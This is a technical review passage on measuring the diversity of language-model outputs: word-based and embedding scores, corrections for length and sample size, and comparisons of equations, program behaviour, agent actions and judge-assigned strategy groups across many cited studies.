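Suppose eight answers to "Where is the Louvre?" include four versions of "in Paris", two of "in France" and two of "in London". "In Paris" entails "in France", but "in France" does not entail "in Paris", so the Paris and France answers form separate groups. The three groups have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.04 nats and an effective number of 2.83. Some versions weight each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it, instead of counting them. McCabe and colleagues measured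 the small-sample error of this kind of entropy.

Semantic entropy handles paraphrase better than a word count, since it puts "It's in Paris" and "The museum is in the French capital" in the same group. It suits short factual answers, which make a single claim. With long solutions, the groups don't correspond to strategies, and they depend on what the model compares. If it compares only the conclusions, two proofs of the same formula entail each other and form one group, whatever their methods. If it compares the complete texts, each proof probably contains intermediate claims that the other lacks, so every output may form its own group even when all of them follow the same method.

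### Text length

Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same, because each repeated "the" adds to the total number of words but not to the number of different words. In Shaib and colleagues' data, full news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 on their n-gram measure, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the full articles and 2.37 for the openings. Both sets came from the same journalists and covered the same events, so the differences are unlikely to reflect how varied the writing was.

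Shaib and colleagues found that scores based on the number of different words all correlated strongly with text length. Scores based on pairwise similarity correlated moderately with length, and Self-BLEU correlated weakly. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths can't be meaningfully compared.

RLVR often changes the length of a model's responses, which affects distinct-n. In Wu and colleagues' study, for example, DAPO-32B's responses became longer and ProRL-1.5B's became shorter. Without a correction for length, distinct-n would tend to fall for DAPO-32B and rise for ProRL-1.5B, even if neither had become more or less varied.

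The simplest correction is to cut all texts to the same length. Shaib and colleagues shortened every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, and this changed which of the six models looked most repetitive. Before the cut, StableLM had the highest compression ratio, at 2.72, and Llama-2 had 2.54. Afterwards, Llama-2 had the highest, at 2.96, and StableLM had 2.39. One possible reason is that a cut keeps only the openings, where models often use stock phrases. Cutting can also remove the successful method from a long mathematical solution, where it may appear only after several failed attempts. Guo and colleagues avoid cutting the texts by drawing 40,000 n-grams at random from each collection.

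The compression ratio is unsuitable for long reasoning outputs unless the compressor can look back further than gzip, which detects repeated text only within the previous 32,768 bytes. A 10,000-token response in English takes up roughly 40,000 bytes, so gzip would find almost no repetition between two such responses, even if they were identical.

Embedding models also limit input length. A popular small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default uses only the first 256 tokens, about 5% or less of an average response from the trained models in Wu and colleagues' study. The alternative is to cut a text into pieces, embed each piece and average the results. But if two solutions consist of ten unrelated pieces each and differ in only one, their averaged embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, even if that piece contains the step that makes the methods different. Averaging also ignores order, so rearranging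 a text's pieces doesn't change its embedding.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, by Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), corrects for length with a statistical model. They drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts on four kinds of task, from three models before and after fine-tuning, and computed the mean pairwise cosine distance within each set. Longer outputs generally had smaller distances. At equal length and typical token entropy, fine-tuning still lowered diversity, enough to reduce a distance of 0.20 to about 0.15. Fine-tuning also made the relationship between token entropy and embedding diversity nearly three times as steep. The same drop in token entropy can therefore accompany a small or a large change in embedding diversity, depending on how a model was trained.

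Correcting for message length can change a result considerably. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, compared conversations among copies of a language model with Reddit discussions, measuring how far later messages moved from the first one. The average cosine distance was 0.327 lower for the models. Adjusting for message length reduced this gap to 0.209 or 0.250, depending on the form of the adjustment, so length accounted for about 36% or 24% of the original difference.

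In a stricter comparison, Kong and colleagues gave the models the same questions as the Reddit threads, kept 20,000 tokens of each discussion and divided these into pieces of 100 tokens. The Vendi score for 20 successive pieces, divided by 20, still averaged 0.56 for the people and 0.25 for the models. The Reddit discussions also had more participants than the three-way conversations between models, and adjusting for that reduced the gap from 0.313 to 0.225. These figures measure variety within a conversation rather than within a sample set, but differences in length or number of contributors can also distort comparisons between sample sets.

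### Sample size

The number of outputs affects most of these scores too. Distinct-n falls as the sample grows because later outputs reuse words from earlier ones. Self-BLEU rises if all the other outputs serve as references, since each additional output adds another possible match. Mean pairwise cosine distance stays the same on average because every pair is a random sample of two outputs from the model.

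The Vendi score rises with sample size. The next table supposes that every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.9, however many outputs there are:

| Number of outputs | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score | Vendi score divided by number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.92 | 0.06 |

Dividing by the number of outputs reverses the dependence on sample size rather than removing it, so the larger sample now looks less diverse. The division is harmless in Kong and colleagues' comparison only because every set had 20 pieces.

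This dependence can mislead a researcher who scores only correct solutions. In the earlier example, a model has 6 correct solutions before training and 30 afterwards. Suppose any two solutions from the same stage have a similarity of 0.9. The Vendi score then rises from 1.52 to 1.90, although the solutions are no less similar to one another. As with entropy, the researcher can avoid this by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, for instance by averaging the scores of many random sets of six from the later 30.

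Small samples also make scores less reliable, even where they introduce no bias. Kong and colleagues ran each of five models six times and checked how uncertain their estimate of diversity between runs would have been with fewer runs. The standard error averaged 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six.

### The choice of encoder and kernel

An encoder is the model that turns texts into embeddings, and different encoders give different scores for the same texts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, compared ways of producing scientific ideas with an 8B model. In one method the model answers directly. In another, five copies of it read and revise each other's answers before one answer is selected. A third method modifies the debate to keep the copies apart, by giving each a different style of thinking and showing it only the least similar answers.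 The researchers computed Vendi scores for sets of five final answers with five encoders:

| Encoder | Direct answer | Standard debate | Modified debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
| Jina-v3 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-Emb | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BGE-base | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| Gemma-300M | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.36 |

Changing the encoder from MiniLM-L6 to BGE-base lowers the score of the direct answers by 0.88, which is more than the difference between the best and worst methods under any one encoder. Two papers may therefore report scores of 2.5 and 1.7 for equally varied outputs. The ranking of the methods depends much less on the encoder. Across the six methods in the full comparison, the rankings from the other four encoders had an average correlation of 0.93 with the MiniLM-L6 ranking.

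All five encoders rank the modified debate first. The difference between standard debate and direct answers is smaller, and its direction depends on the encoder. Standard debate scores lower than direct answers with four of the encoders and higher with Qwen3-Emb, so a paper that used only one encoder could report either result.

Choraria and colleagues made a similar check by computing Vendi scores from two representations, embeddings from the encoder BGE-M3 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF gives each text one number for every word and two-word sequence. The number is larger if the text uses that word or sequence often and few other texts use it. TF-IDF gave higher Vendi scores because many solutions with different words had similar embeddings. Under both representations, models that had only been pretrained scored higher than the versions trained to follow instructions in all three model families.

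The agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one encoder. Still, a pretrained model that writes in a more erratic style could score higher on both representations without using more methods. Choraria and colleagues also measured the root mean square distance of the embeddings from their average and found the same order of models. This check adds little, because for n embeddings of length 1, the square of that distance is always (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise cosine distance, so the two measures must rank sets of the same size in the same order.

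The Vendi score also depends on the kernel, the function that converts a pair of embeddings into an entry of K. Choraria and colleagues used cosine similarity and, as an alternative, a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which in their version is exp(c − 1) for a cosine similarity of c. The RBF kernel gives two unrelated outputs (c = 0) a similarity of 0.37 instead of 0, so four such outputs score 3.36 instead of 4, and the two identical pairs score 1.87 instead of 2. In the study, it compressed the range of scores but preserved the main ordering of the models.

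### Wrong and incoherent outputs

A diversity score computed over all outputs depends on accuracy, because a model can solve a problem correctly in only a few ways but can fail in a great many. Suppose that two of four outputs are correct and identical, while the other two fail in unrelated ways and have zero similarity to every other output. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2.83. If training makes all four outputs correct and identical to the original two, the score falls to 1. It falls only because the errors are gone, since the correct solutions are as varied as before.

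Choraria and colleagues found signs of this when they recomputed the scores separately for correct and incorrect responses. The pretrained models' incorrect responses varied more than their correct ones. For pretrained Nemotron, the root mean square distance from the average was 0.57 for incorrect responses and 0.41 for correct ones. The gap was smaller for pretrained Qwen (0.36 and 0.30) and OLMo (0.40 and 0.36), and there was almost no gap for several of the instruction-trained models.

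The size of these gaps is uncertain because there are usually different numbers of correct and incorrect responses, which affects the Vendi score and, in small sets, the distance from the average. The two groups also come from partly different questions, since a question counts toward a group only if it has at least two responses of that kind. Hard questions therefore contribute more to the figures for incorrect responses. Comparing equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses to each question would be more convincing.

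Incoherent text causes a different problem, because its effect on a score is hard to predict. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy or irrelevant content can raise semantic diversity. Kong and colleagues observed this after they trained a 7B model with reinforcement learning to produce more diverse text. This training was the only one of their 13 kinds of intervention that significantly increased the average distance between runs. In the transcripts, they found that the model had begun to repeat nonsensical sequences, and that the runs looked different because each repeated a different sequence.

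In another of their experiments, incoherence had the opposite effect on embedding scores. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, and many outputs became fragments of unrelated words and symbols. Yet the average cosine distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini. Perhaps the encoder gave the jumbled text similar embeddings, although Kong and colleagues did not establish the cause. A word count would have ranked these outputs as by far the most varied and the embedding score as the least varied. Neither score would have shown that the text was useless, so evaluators have to check quality first.

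### What surface scores are good for

The main advantage of surface scores is that they are quick and inexpensive to compute. Gzip can process a large collection quickly on an ordinary computer, and no one has to write a labelling guide or pay for a judge. Scores that compare every pair of texts are slower on large collections, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores for about 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours. A set of 32 sampled outputs has only 496 pairs, so computing time is not a problem.

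Surface scores also come out essentially the same each time if the texts, software and settings are the same, whereas the two judges in Lee and colleagues' study counted different numbers of strategies in the same solutions. This repeatability makes surface scores convenient for tracking one model through training, as long as the prompts, encoder, sample size and text length stay the same or the analysis corrects for changes in them.

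These scores work well for detecting repetition. Shaib and colleagues scored stories that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The average lengths were almost equal, at 370 to 375 words. Every score they report for these stories ranked the ones written alone as the most varied and those written with the instruction-trained model as the least. The differences were small. Compression ratios, which are higher for more repetitive text, were 2.90 for stories written alone, 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 3.06 for those written with the instruction-trained model. They also compared five collections of training instructions. One machine-generated collection had a ratio of 4.19, while the others ranged from 2.58 to 3.12, and it remained the most repetitive after a correction for length.

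Many word-based scores measure nearly the same thing, so reporting all of them adds little. Shaib and colleagues recommend the compression ratio as the main score because it correlated moderately or strongly with most of the others. They also recommend its part-of-speech variant, which found the most differences between human and machine summaries, and a count of four-word sequences that recur in other outputs. Their last recommendation is Self-BLEU, because it correlated only weakly with the rest.

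That last recommendation may not carry over to sample sets. Each summary in the study was about a different article, so there was little overlap to measure, and Self-BLEU never exceeded 0.05. For sets of answers to the same prompt, Nguyen and colleagues' figures correspond to Self-BLEU values between 0.17 and 0.52. Over this wider range, Self-BLEU might agree more closely with the other scores.

The evidence that embedding scores reflect meaning is encouraging but limited. Kong and colleagues had two language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of conversation excerpts, and the ratings correlated with cosine distance at −0.86 and −0.72. Nguyen and colleagues asked people which of two sets of answers was more diverse, and the Vendi score agreed with them in 88% of cases. But people chose the modified debate for 35 of the 40 prompts, so a score that always favoured that method would have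 agreed just as often. Neither study tested whether the scores respond to a change of strategy, which requires sets whose strategies are already known.

Without such a test, low diversity is more informative than high diversity, at least for word-based scores. If 32 solutions are word-for-word copies, they must use the same strategy, but if they share few phrases, they may use anywhere from one to 32 strategies.

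## Comparing equations, steps, program behaviour and agent actions

Researchers have tried to exclude differences in wording by comparing only the equations in a mathematical solution, the operations in a program, or the actions of an agent. Each measure needs a rule for when two items count as the same. The rule can produce a false positive, counting solutions that share a method as different, or a false negative, missing a difference in method.

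### Equations and solution steps

*Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measures diversity as the number of different equations in 16 responses to a question, divided by the total number of equations. Suppose one response solves a quadratic by writing x² + 5x + 6 = 0 and then (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, and another writes x² + 5x = −6 and then (x + 3)(x + 2) = 0. If equations count as the same only when they are written identically, these two responses get the maximum score of 1, although both factorise the same quadratic. Lee and colleagues class this ratio as a surface measure because such changes of notation can inflate it.

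The measure can also miss a difference in method. If seven people all shake hands with one another, there are 6 × 7 / 2 = 21 handshakes. One solution counts six handshakes for each of the seven people, then halves the total because every handshake involves two people. Another counts six handshakes for the first person, five new ones for the second, and so on, then applies the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 6. If both solutions give this reasoning in words and the final equation is the only one they contain, the measure treats them as identical.

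*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares only correct responses, which helps because any calculation error creates a new equation. Its score is the average share of a response's equations that appear in no other correct response. This score ignores any strategy that the model uses more than once. Suppose four correct responses use two strategies twice each, and responses with the same strategy contain the same equations. Every equation then appears in another response, so the score is 0, as it would be if all four used one strategy. The ratio of distinct equations to total equations does distinguish these cases. If all the responses contain the same number of equations, the ratio is 1/2 with two strategies and 1/4 with one.

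*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect of notation by having a language model translate each solution into a list of normalised arithmetic steps, called its computation flow. "Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each, which gives 18" becomes 9 × 2 = 18, as does any paraphrase. The score is the number of different steps across all the solutions divided by the total number of steps. It still gives a false positive when one solution subtracts 7 eggs from 16 and another subtracts 3 and then 4, because the steps differ but the plan is the same. The two handshake arguments are again a false negative, since both multiply 6 by 7 and divide by 2.

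The study asked five models for up to five independent solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The models ranked differently by wording and by arithmetic:

| Model | Share of word sequences that are different | Share of arithmetic steps that are different |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 47.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | 31.5% |
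| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 33.1% | 47.7% |

The models with the most and least varied wording swapped places when ranked by how varied their arithmetic was, while the other three stayed in the same order.

Asking a model to list several solutions in one reply raised the share of different steps to between 56% and 65%, but these replies contained only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, compared with 4.2 to 5.0 for independent sampling. Like distinct-n, the share tends to be higher for smaller sets, which probably explains some of the increase but can't explain all of it. When Troshin and colleagues requested solutions one at a time and showed the model its earlier ones, the sets were about as large as under independent sampling, and the share was still 56% to 80%.

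Arithmetic is a poor summary of a proof, where the important step may be a choice of what to assume. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare steps by meaning instead. A language model summarises each solution as a short list of steps, and an encoder turns every step into an embedding. Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) is the average distance from each step of the shorter list to the closest step of the longer one:

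RPD = (1/m) × Σ over i of [smallest value over j of 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Here a₁ to aₘ are the embeddings of the steps in the shorter list, and each bⱼ is the embedding of a step in the longer list. If two of three steps have exact counterparts and the third has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest match, RPD is 0.6/3, or 0.2. Describing the same solution in more detail adds little distance, and the order of the steps has no effect. When Ju and colleagues used RPD to pick the most different pair of solutions to each problem, an LLM judge found different strategies in 53% of the pairs, compared with 27% of random pairs.

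Averaging can obscure a decisive step, as it can with embeddings. If nine steps are identical and the tenth, at a distance of 0.5, changes the whole method, the RPD is 0.05. Ten steps that each differ by 0.05 because of paraphrase give the same RPD.

*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026), which also uses RPD, says that matching steps from the shorter solution to the longer one ensures that a new step registers. This works only if the new step is in the shorter solution. Suppose a short solution factorises a quadratic and reads off the roots, while a longer one completes the square, takes square roots, then checks the result by factorising and reading off the roots. Every step of the short solution has a match in the longer one, so RPD is close to zero.

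To find problems that can be solved in more than one way, Ju and colleagues compute each solution's average RPD from all the others and take the highest average. If 15 of 16 solutions are identical and the last is 0.4 away from them, the average over all pairs is only 0.05, but the highest individual average is 0.4. This method detects a rare alternative well, but it doesn't show how many alternatives there are, because 16 solutions that all differ from one another by 0.4 would also score 0.4.

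### Program structure and execution

Researchers can compare programs in more ways because a computer can parse and run them. A syntax tree records how a program's loops, conditions and operations are nested. A program dependency graph links each statement to those that supply its data or control whether it runs. Researchers can also compare programs' outputs or their execution traces, which log the values of variables line by line. A narrower log keeps only the intermediate solutions, such as a half-sorted list.

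Some examples in the next table involve searching a tree of possibilities. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first search explores all branches one level at a time.

| What is compared | What counts as the same | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | The same nesting of operations | Depth-first search written with a loop or with a function that calls itself | Always visiting the nearest city or always the farthest |
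| Dependency graph | The same links between statements | Finding a total and a maximum in one loop or in two | Depth-first and breadth-first search, which may differ only in taking the newest or oldest item from a list |
| Output | The same results on the test inputs | One route planner that breaks ties in two ways | Insertion sort and bubble sort |
| Execution trace | The same values in the same order | An added counter that affects nothing | One decisive choice among thousands of routine entries |
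| Intermediate solutions | The same sequence of partial results | Matrix multiplication with its loops in a different order | Finding the smallest remaining number by scanning a list or by using a faster data structure |

The result of comparing outputs also depends on the test inputs. A test on 1900 alone can't distinguish the repaired leap-year function from the hard-coded answer. Comparing outputs is better for detecting different readings of an ambiguous task than for detecting different methods.

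Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, give the example of the nearest and farthest cities. The two programs differ in a single function call, and their syntax trees have a similarity of 1.0. Zhang and Lu propose BehaveSim, which compares intermediate solutions. It lines up the two sequences in order, lets one stage match several stages of the other sequence, and finds the alignment with the smallest total distance:

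similarity = 1 − (total distance of the best alignment) / (length of the shorter sequence)

How similar two programs appear depends on the input. Insertion sort and bubble sort make the same two swaps on the list 3, 1, 2, but on 4, 3, 2, 1 they diverge at the third swap. BehaveSim therefore averages over many inputs and starting points.

Zhang and Lu tested 13 scores on 30 pairs of programs that they had sorted by text, behaviour and result. These are the average similarities for five of the scores:

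| Score | Similar text, different behaviour, same result | Similar text, different behaviour and result | Different text, same behaviour and result | Different text and behaviour, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Jina code embedding | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Execution trace, embedded with Qwen3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
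| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A good measure of method should score pairs with the same behaviour highest, and only BehaveSim did. However, the test favours BehaveSim because its categories are based on behaviour, which is what BehaveSim compares. Some of the categories also contain only three or four pairs. BehaveSim's main limitation is that it applies only to programs that build or improve a solution in stages, so it can't be used on the leap-year function, which has no intermediate solutions to compare.

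### How DivAlgo measures algorithms

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) wanted to compare models with human programmers on ordinary competition problems, most of which BehaveSim can't handle. They started from CodeContests+, a collection of 11,690 problems with correct human solutions, and kept only C++ solutions so that differences between programming languages would not affect the scores. They then removed 1,326 problems with fewer than 20 such solutions, 205 without a problem statement and 966 duplicates, leaving 9,193.

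The benchmark was built by searching each problem's human solutions for two that used different algorithms. Having LLM judges compare every pair would have cost too much, so dependency graphs and a code encoder were used to pick programs that were far apart, and five random programs were added as a control. This gave a shortlist of typically 19 programs. Two inexpensive judges examined the three least similar pairs, and a third broke ties. The finished benchmark has 7,623 problems, each with a selected pair and a larger pool of human solutions, usually about 25.

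A language model then labelled both programs in each pair on three layers. There are 13 labels for the paradigm, such as greedy (take the best immediate option) or dynamic programming (solve small subproblems and reuse their answers). Another 64 describe techniques, such as binary search, and 22 describe data structures, such as arrays. The pairs divide as follows:

| Broadest layer on which the two programs differ | Problems | Share |
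|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 3,276 | 43% |
| Technique | 2,000 | 26% |
| Data structure | 1,672 | 22% |
| None | 675 | 9% |

The judges helped select all of these pairs because their algorithms seemed different, yet 675 pairs have identical labels. Either the selection was wrong in these cases or the labels are too coarse. For example, two dynamic programs may divide a problem into different subproblems and still get the same labels. The labels can also make programs seem more different than they are, as when the only difference is that one uses a fixed-size array and the other a resizable one.

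Jangra and Muresan needed a cheaper method than judges to score more than a million model outputs. They fine-tuned the code encoder on 14,195 pairs that three judges had rated for similarity, then computed Vendi scores from its embeddings. They checked the encoder against the majority verdict of six judges on 700 other pairs. The AUC for this check is the probability that the encoder gives a lower similarity to a random pair with different algorithms than to a random pair with the same algorithm. A perfect encoder would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would have 0.5.

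Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.727, while dependency graphs reached 0.577. The trained score is therefore still wrong on more than a quarter of such comparisons. Its agreement with the panel may also be overstated, because three of the panel's six judges also rated the training pairs. On Zhang and Lu's pairs with different text, fine-tuning widened the gap between same-behaviour and different-behaviour pairs from 0.08 to 0.23, compared with a gap of 0.54 for BehaveSim.

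### Comparing models with human programmers

Jangra and Muresan had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 test problems and measured the diversity of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest Vendi score of the models, at 4.84, compared with 14.27 for the human solutions. That is 34% of the human score, but the paper's headline figure is about 31%.

The discrepancy comes from sample size. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average of 42.8 correct solutions per problem, compared with 26.6 in the human pool, and larger sets tend to have higher Vendi scores. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly sampled as many solutions from each set as the smaller one contained. The average Vendi scores were then 4.18 for the model and 13.29 for people, so the model's score was 31% of the human score.

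Equal numbers make each model comparable with people but do not make the models comparable with one another:

| Model | Solutions drawn per problem | Model's Vendi score | Human Vendi score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

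Qwen2.5-0.5B looks almost as diverse as people because it rarely succeeds. It solved only 49 problems at least twice. The human score can't be much above eight, because there are only about eight human programs per problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer ranks first when the samples are matched, although Flash-Lite's score covers fewer problems.

Mean pairwise distance doesn't depend on sample size in this way, and it also shows that the models vary less than people. The size of the gap depends on how distance is measured. Gemini 3.8 Flash's mean distance is 47% of the human value with the trained encoder (0.175 against 0.374) and 21% with dependency graphs (0.046 against 0.215). So the 31% doesn't mean that the model can produce 31% of the algorithms that people use.

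Parts of the design may exaggerate the gap. The human solutions presumably come from many programmers with their own habits, and the trained score is probably still affected by style. The benchmark also favours problems that people were already known to solve differently. *DivAlgo* does not state how the researchers chose about 25 human solutions per problem from the many more available. If they favoured dissimilar programs, as they did in making the shortlists, the human score is too high.

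Prompting for diversity narrowed the gap considerably. Jangra and Muresan tried several methods with three models, and Gemma 4 31B gained the most:

| How Gemma 4 31B wrote its solutions | Model's Vendi score | Human Vendi score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, temperature 0.2 | 3.42 | 13.18 | 26% |
| Independently, temperature 0.8 | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Independently, temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 13.16 | 35% |
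| Five in one reply | 7.45 | 13.01 | 57% |
| One at a time, with a request for a fundamentally different approach | 8.83 | 13.31 | 66% |

The paper also reports 70.5% for the last method. That figure covers only the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from the model and from people, with 25 drawn from each, while the 66% covers all 920 problems that the model solved at least twice. Asking for new approaches lowered the share of correct solutions only slightly, from 76.8% to 74.2%. Low diversity under ordinary sampling therefore doesn't show that a model can't use other methods. Pooling ordinary solutions from all 24 models gave a score of 6.69, less than Gemma achieved alone when asked for new approaches.

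Another test measured how often a set of ten solutions included a match for each program in the selected pair, counting one shared label on the relevant layer as a match. When the programs differed in paradigm, Gemma's independent solutions matched both for 28.2% of problems, its solutions after requests for new approaches for 60.8%, and ten other human solutions for 70.0%. When the programs differed only in data structure, the figures were 10.0%, 23.3% and 79.6%, respectively.

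When the prompt named the paradigm that a model did not use by default, the share of solutions that followed it rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%.

The models also tended to use whichever of the two selected approaches was more popular among people, with an average correlation of 0.695. A model that used every approach as often as people do would also show a strong correlation, so this result alone isn't evidence of narrowing.

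### Agent actions and routes

An agent's response usually contains some reasoning and a command, and only the command affects its surroundings. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures diversity at one point in a task as the probability that two responses execute different actions. If n_u of n responses execute action u, the estimate is:

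action diversity = 1 − Σ over u of n_u(n_u − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, if 24 of 32 responses open the fridge and 8 open a drawer, the diversity is 1 − (24 × 23 + 8 × 7)/(32 × 31), or 0.39. The study sampled 32 responses at each of 64 points in simulated household tasks, and at 41 of these points all 32 responses took the same action.

An agent that needs both a knife and an apple can pick up either one first, and the measure counts the two orders as different even though the plan is the same. It counts no difference when two runs both open the fridge, one to take out an apple and the other to cool one. Different actions may also have little effect on the outcome. The study compared two points from the same run and found more action diversity at the point where the original response had been more surprising to the model (0.179 against 0.104). It found no clear sign that the choice of action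 affected later success more at that point.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares whole runs after removing trivial variation. It deletes turns that cancel out in a navigation game, and moves that change nothing or immediately reverse the previous move in a puzzle game. In a simulated web shop, it treats two runs as the same if they buy the same item with the same options by the same kind of route, even if the search terms differ slightly. This gives a false positive when two runs follow the same route but buy different items, because a difference in outcome is counted as a difference in strategy. A false negative is likely when one run searches by brand and another by product features, and both then follow the same route to the same item.

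Their score divides the number of different kinds of successful run by the total number of runs, including failures. Suppose 16 of 20 runs succeed and fall into three kinds, with counts of 10, 4 and 2. The score is 3/20, or 0.15. A second version replaces the three kinds with their effective number, 2.46, and gives 0.12. Like strategy coverage counted over all attempts, both versions combine diversity with accuracy, so readers need the success rate to interpret them.

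Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, describe each run by a list of proportions, called a trajectory descriptor, and average the distances between the descriptors of successful runs. They use two descriptors for household tasks and two for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Runs with the same proportions count as the same:

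| Descriptor | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each type of action | Looking around more often while following the same plan | Fetching the object from a different place |
| Share of visits to each location | A wasted stop on the same route | The same places in a different order |
| Share of each pair of successive moves in Sokoban | Zigzagging instead of walking straight to the same box | The same pattern of moves used to push a different box |
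| Share of time on each square in Sokoban | Walking round the other side of a wall to make the same push | Pushing the boxes in a different order over the same squares |

In one household example, a wasted stop separates two runs almost as much as finding the object in a different place. The agent puts a spray bottle in a cabinet in all eight runs. In three runs it goes to the toilet and then the cabinet, in four it stops at the countertop before the toilet, and in one it goes to the countertop, the dresser and then the cabinet. The location diversity is 0.318. Two runs that both find the bottle at the toilet are 0.41 apart if only one of them stops at the countertop first. Two runs that both stop at the countertop are 0.47 apart if one then finds the bottle at the toilet and the other at the dresser.

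## Strategy labels given by people and by language models

A person reading the runs in Fu and colleagues' household example would see that a wasted stop is unrelated to the method. Researchers therefore also have people or language models read the solutions and decide which ones share a strategy. These readers need instructions about what counts as a difference, and the instructions vary considerably between studies.

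### From solutions to groups

The simplest procedure compares two solutions at a time. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a mathematics problem with two solutions and asked whether the solutions used different strategies. The model could reason briefly before answering yes or no. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce these answers. They score each solution by the share of the other solutions that differ from it, so a set of eight solutions requires 28 comparisons.

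Other researchers ask a judge to sort a whole set of solutions into groups. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. A large judge model reads eight solutions to one problem, writes down its criteria and explains in prose which solutions belong together. Another model extracts the groups from this explanation, and a final call turns them into a list with one group number per solution. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses only one call. For each solution, the judge briefly describes the overall strategy and the methods at key steps, then gives a group number.

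Lee and colleagues had up to 64 correct solutions to a problem and grouped them in batches:

1. They split the solutions into batches of at most eight.
2. GPT-5.2 grouped each batch and gave every group a name and a short description of its core idea.
3. One solution from each group went into a final round, where GPT-5.2 grouped these representatives.
4. Every other solution joined the final group of its representative.

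This costs about $7 for one model's solutions to 150 problems.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, summarised solutions before grouping them. They drew four solutions to each problem from each of 13 models and kept the correct ones. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised the main techniques and tools of each solution, then in a separate call sorted the summaries from all the models into one set of groups, so the groups are comparable across models. Yeo and colleagues also grouped summaries. A summary removes calculations and wording that could distract the grouping model, but it may also omit the step that makes a method different, which the grouping call can't recover.

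Hu and colleagues also used a procedure that starts from human methods. For each of 20 competition problems, they collected published solutions, usually three to five, and merged those with the same core plan to make a list of known methods. They then matched each correct model solution to a method on the list. One geometry problem had five known methods, and a model used two of them across 32 attempts. The list keeps the categories the same for every model, but a valid method that nobody had published gets no credit.

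### Coarse and fine rules

Lee and colleagues define two solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as working with coordinates or with the figure itself

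In early trials, their judge put solutions in separate groups when they shared an idea but differed in notation, formatting or a final check. The final prompt therefore instructs the judge to merge solutions when in doubt. Two solutions should usually be in the same group if the same sentence explains why both work.

The other studies draw the line elsewhere:

| Study | When two solutions share a strategy | Whether different intermediate steps count |
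|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Unless their overall strategies are completely distinct | No |
| Lee and colleagues | If they have the same tools, set-up and viewpoint | Only if they change the main route of the argument |
| Petrov and colleagues | If their techniques and proof structure are similar | Not if the difference is minor or only computational |
| Li and colleagues | If they have the same method, concepts and crucial steps | Yes, if the steps are crucial |
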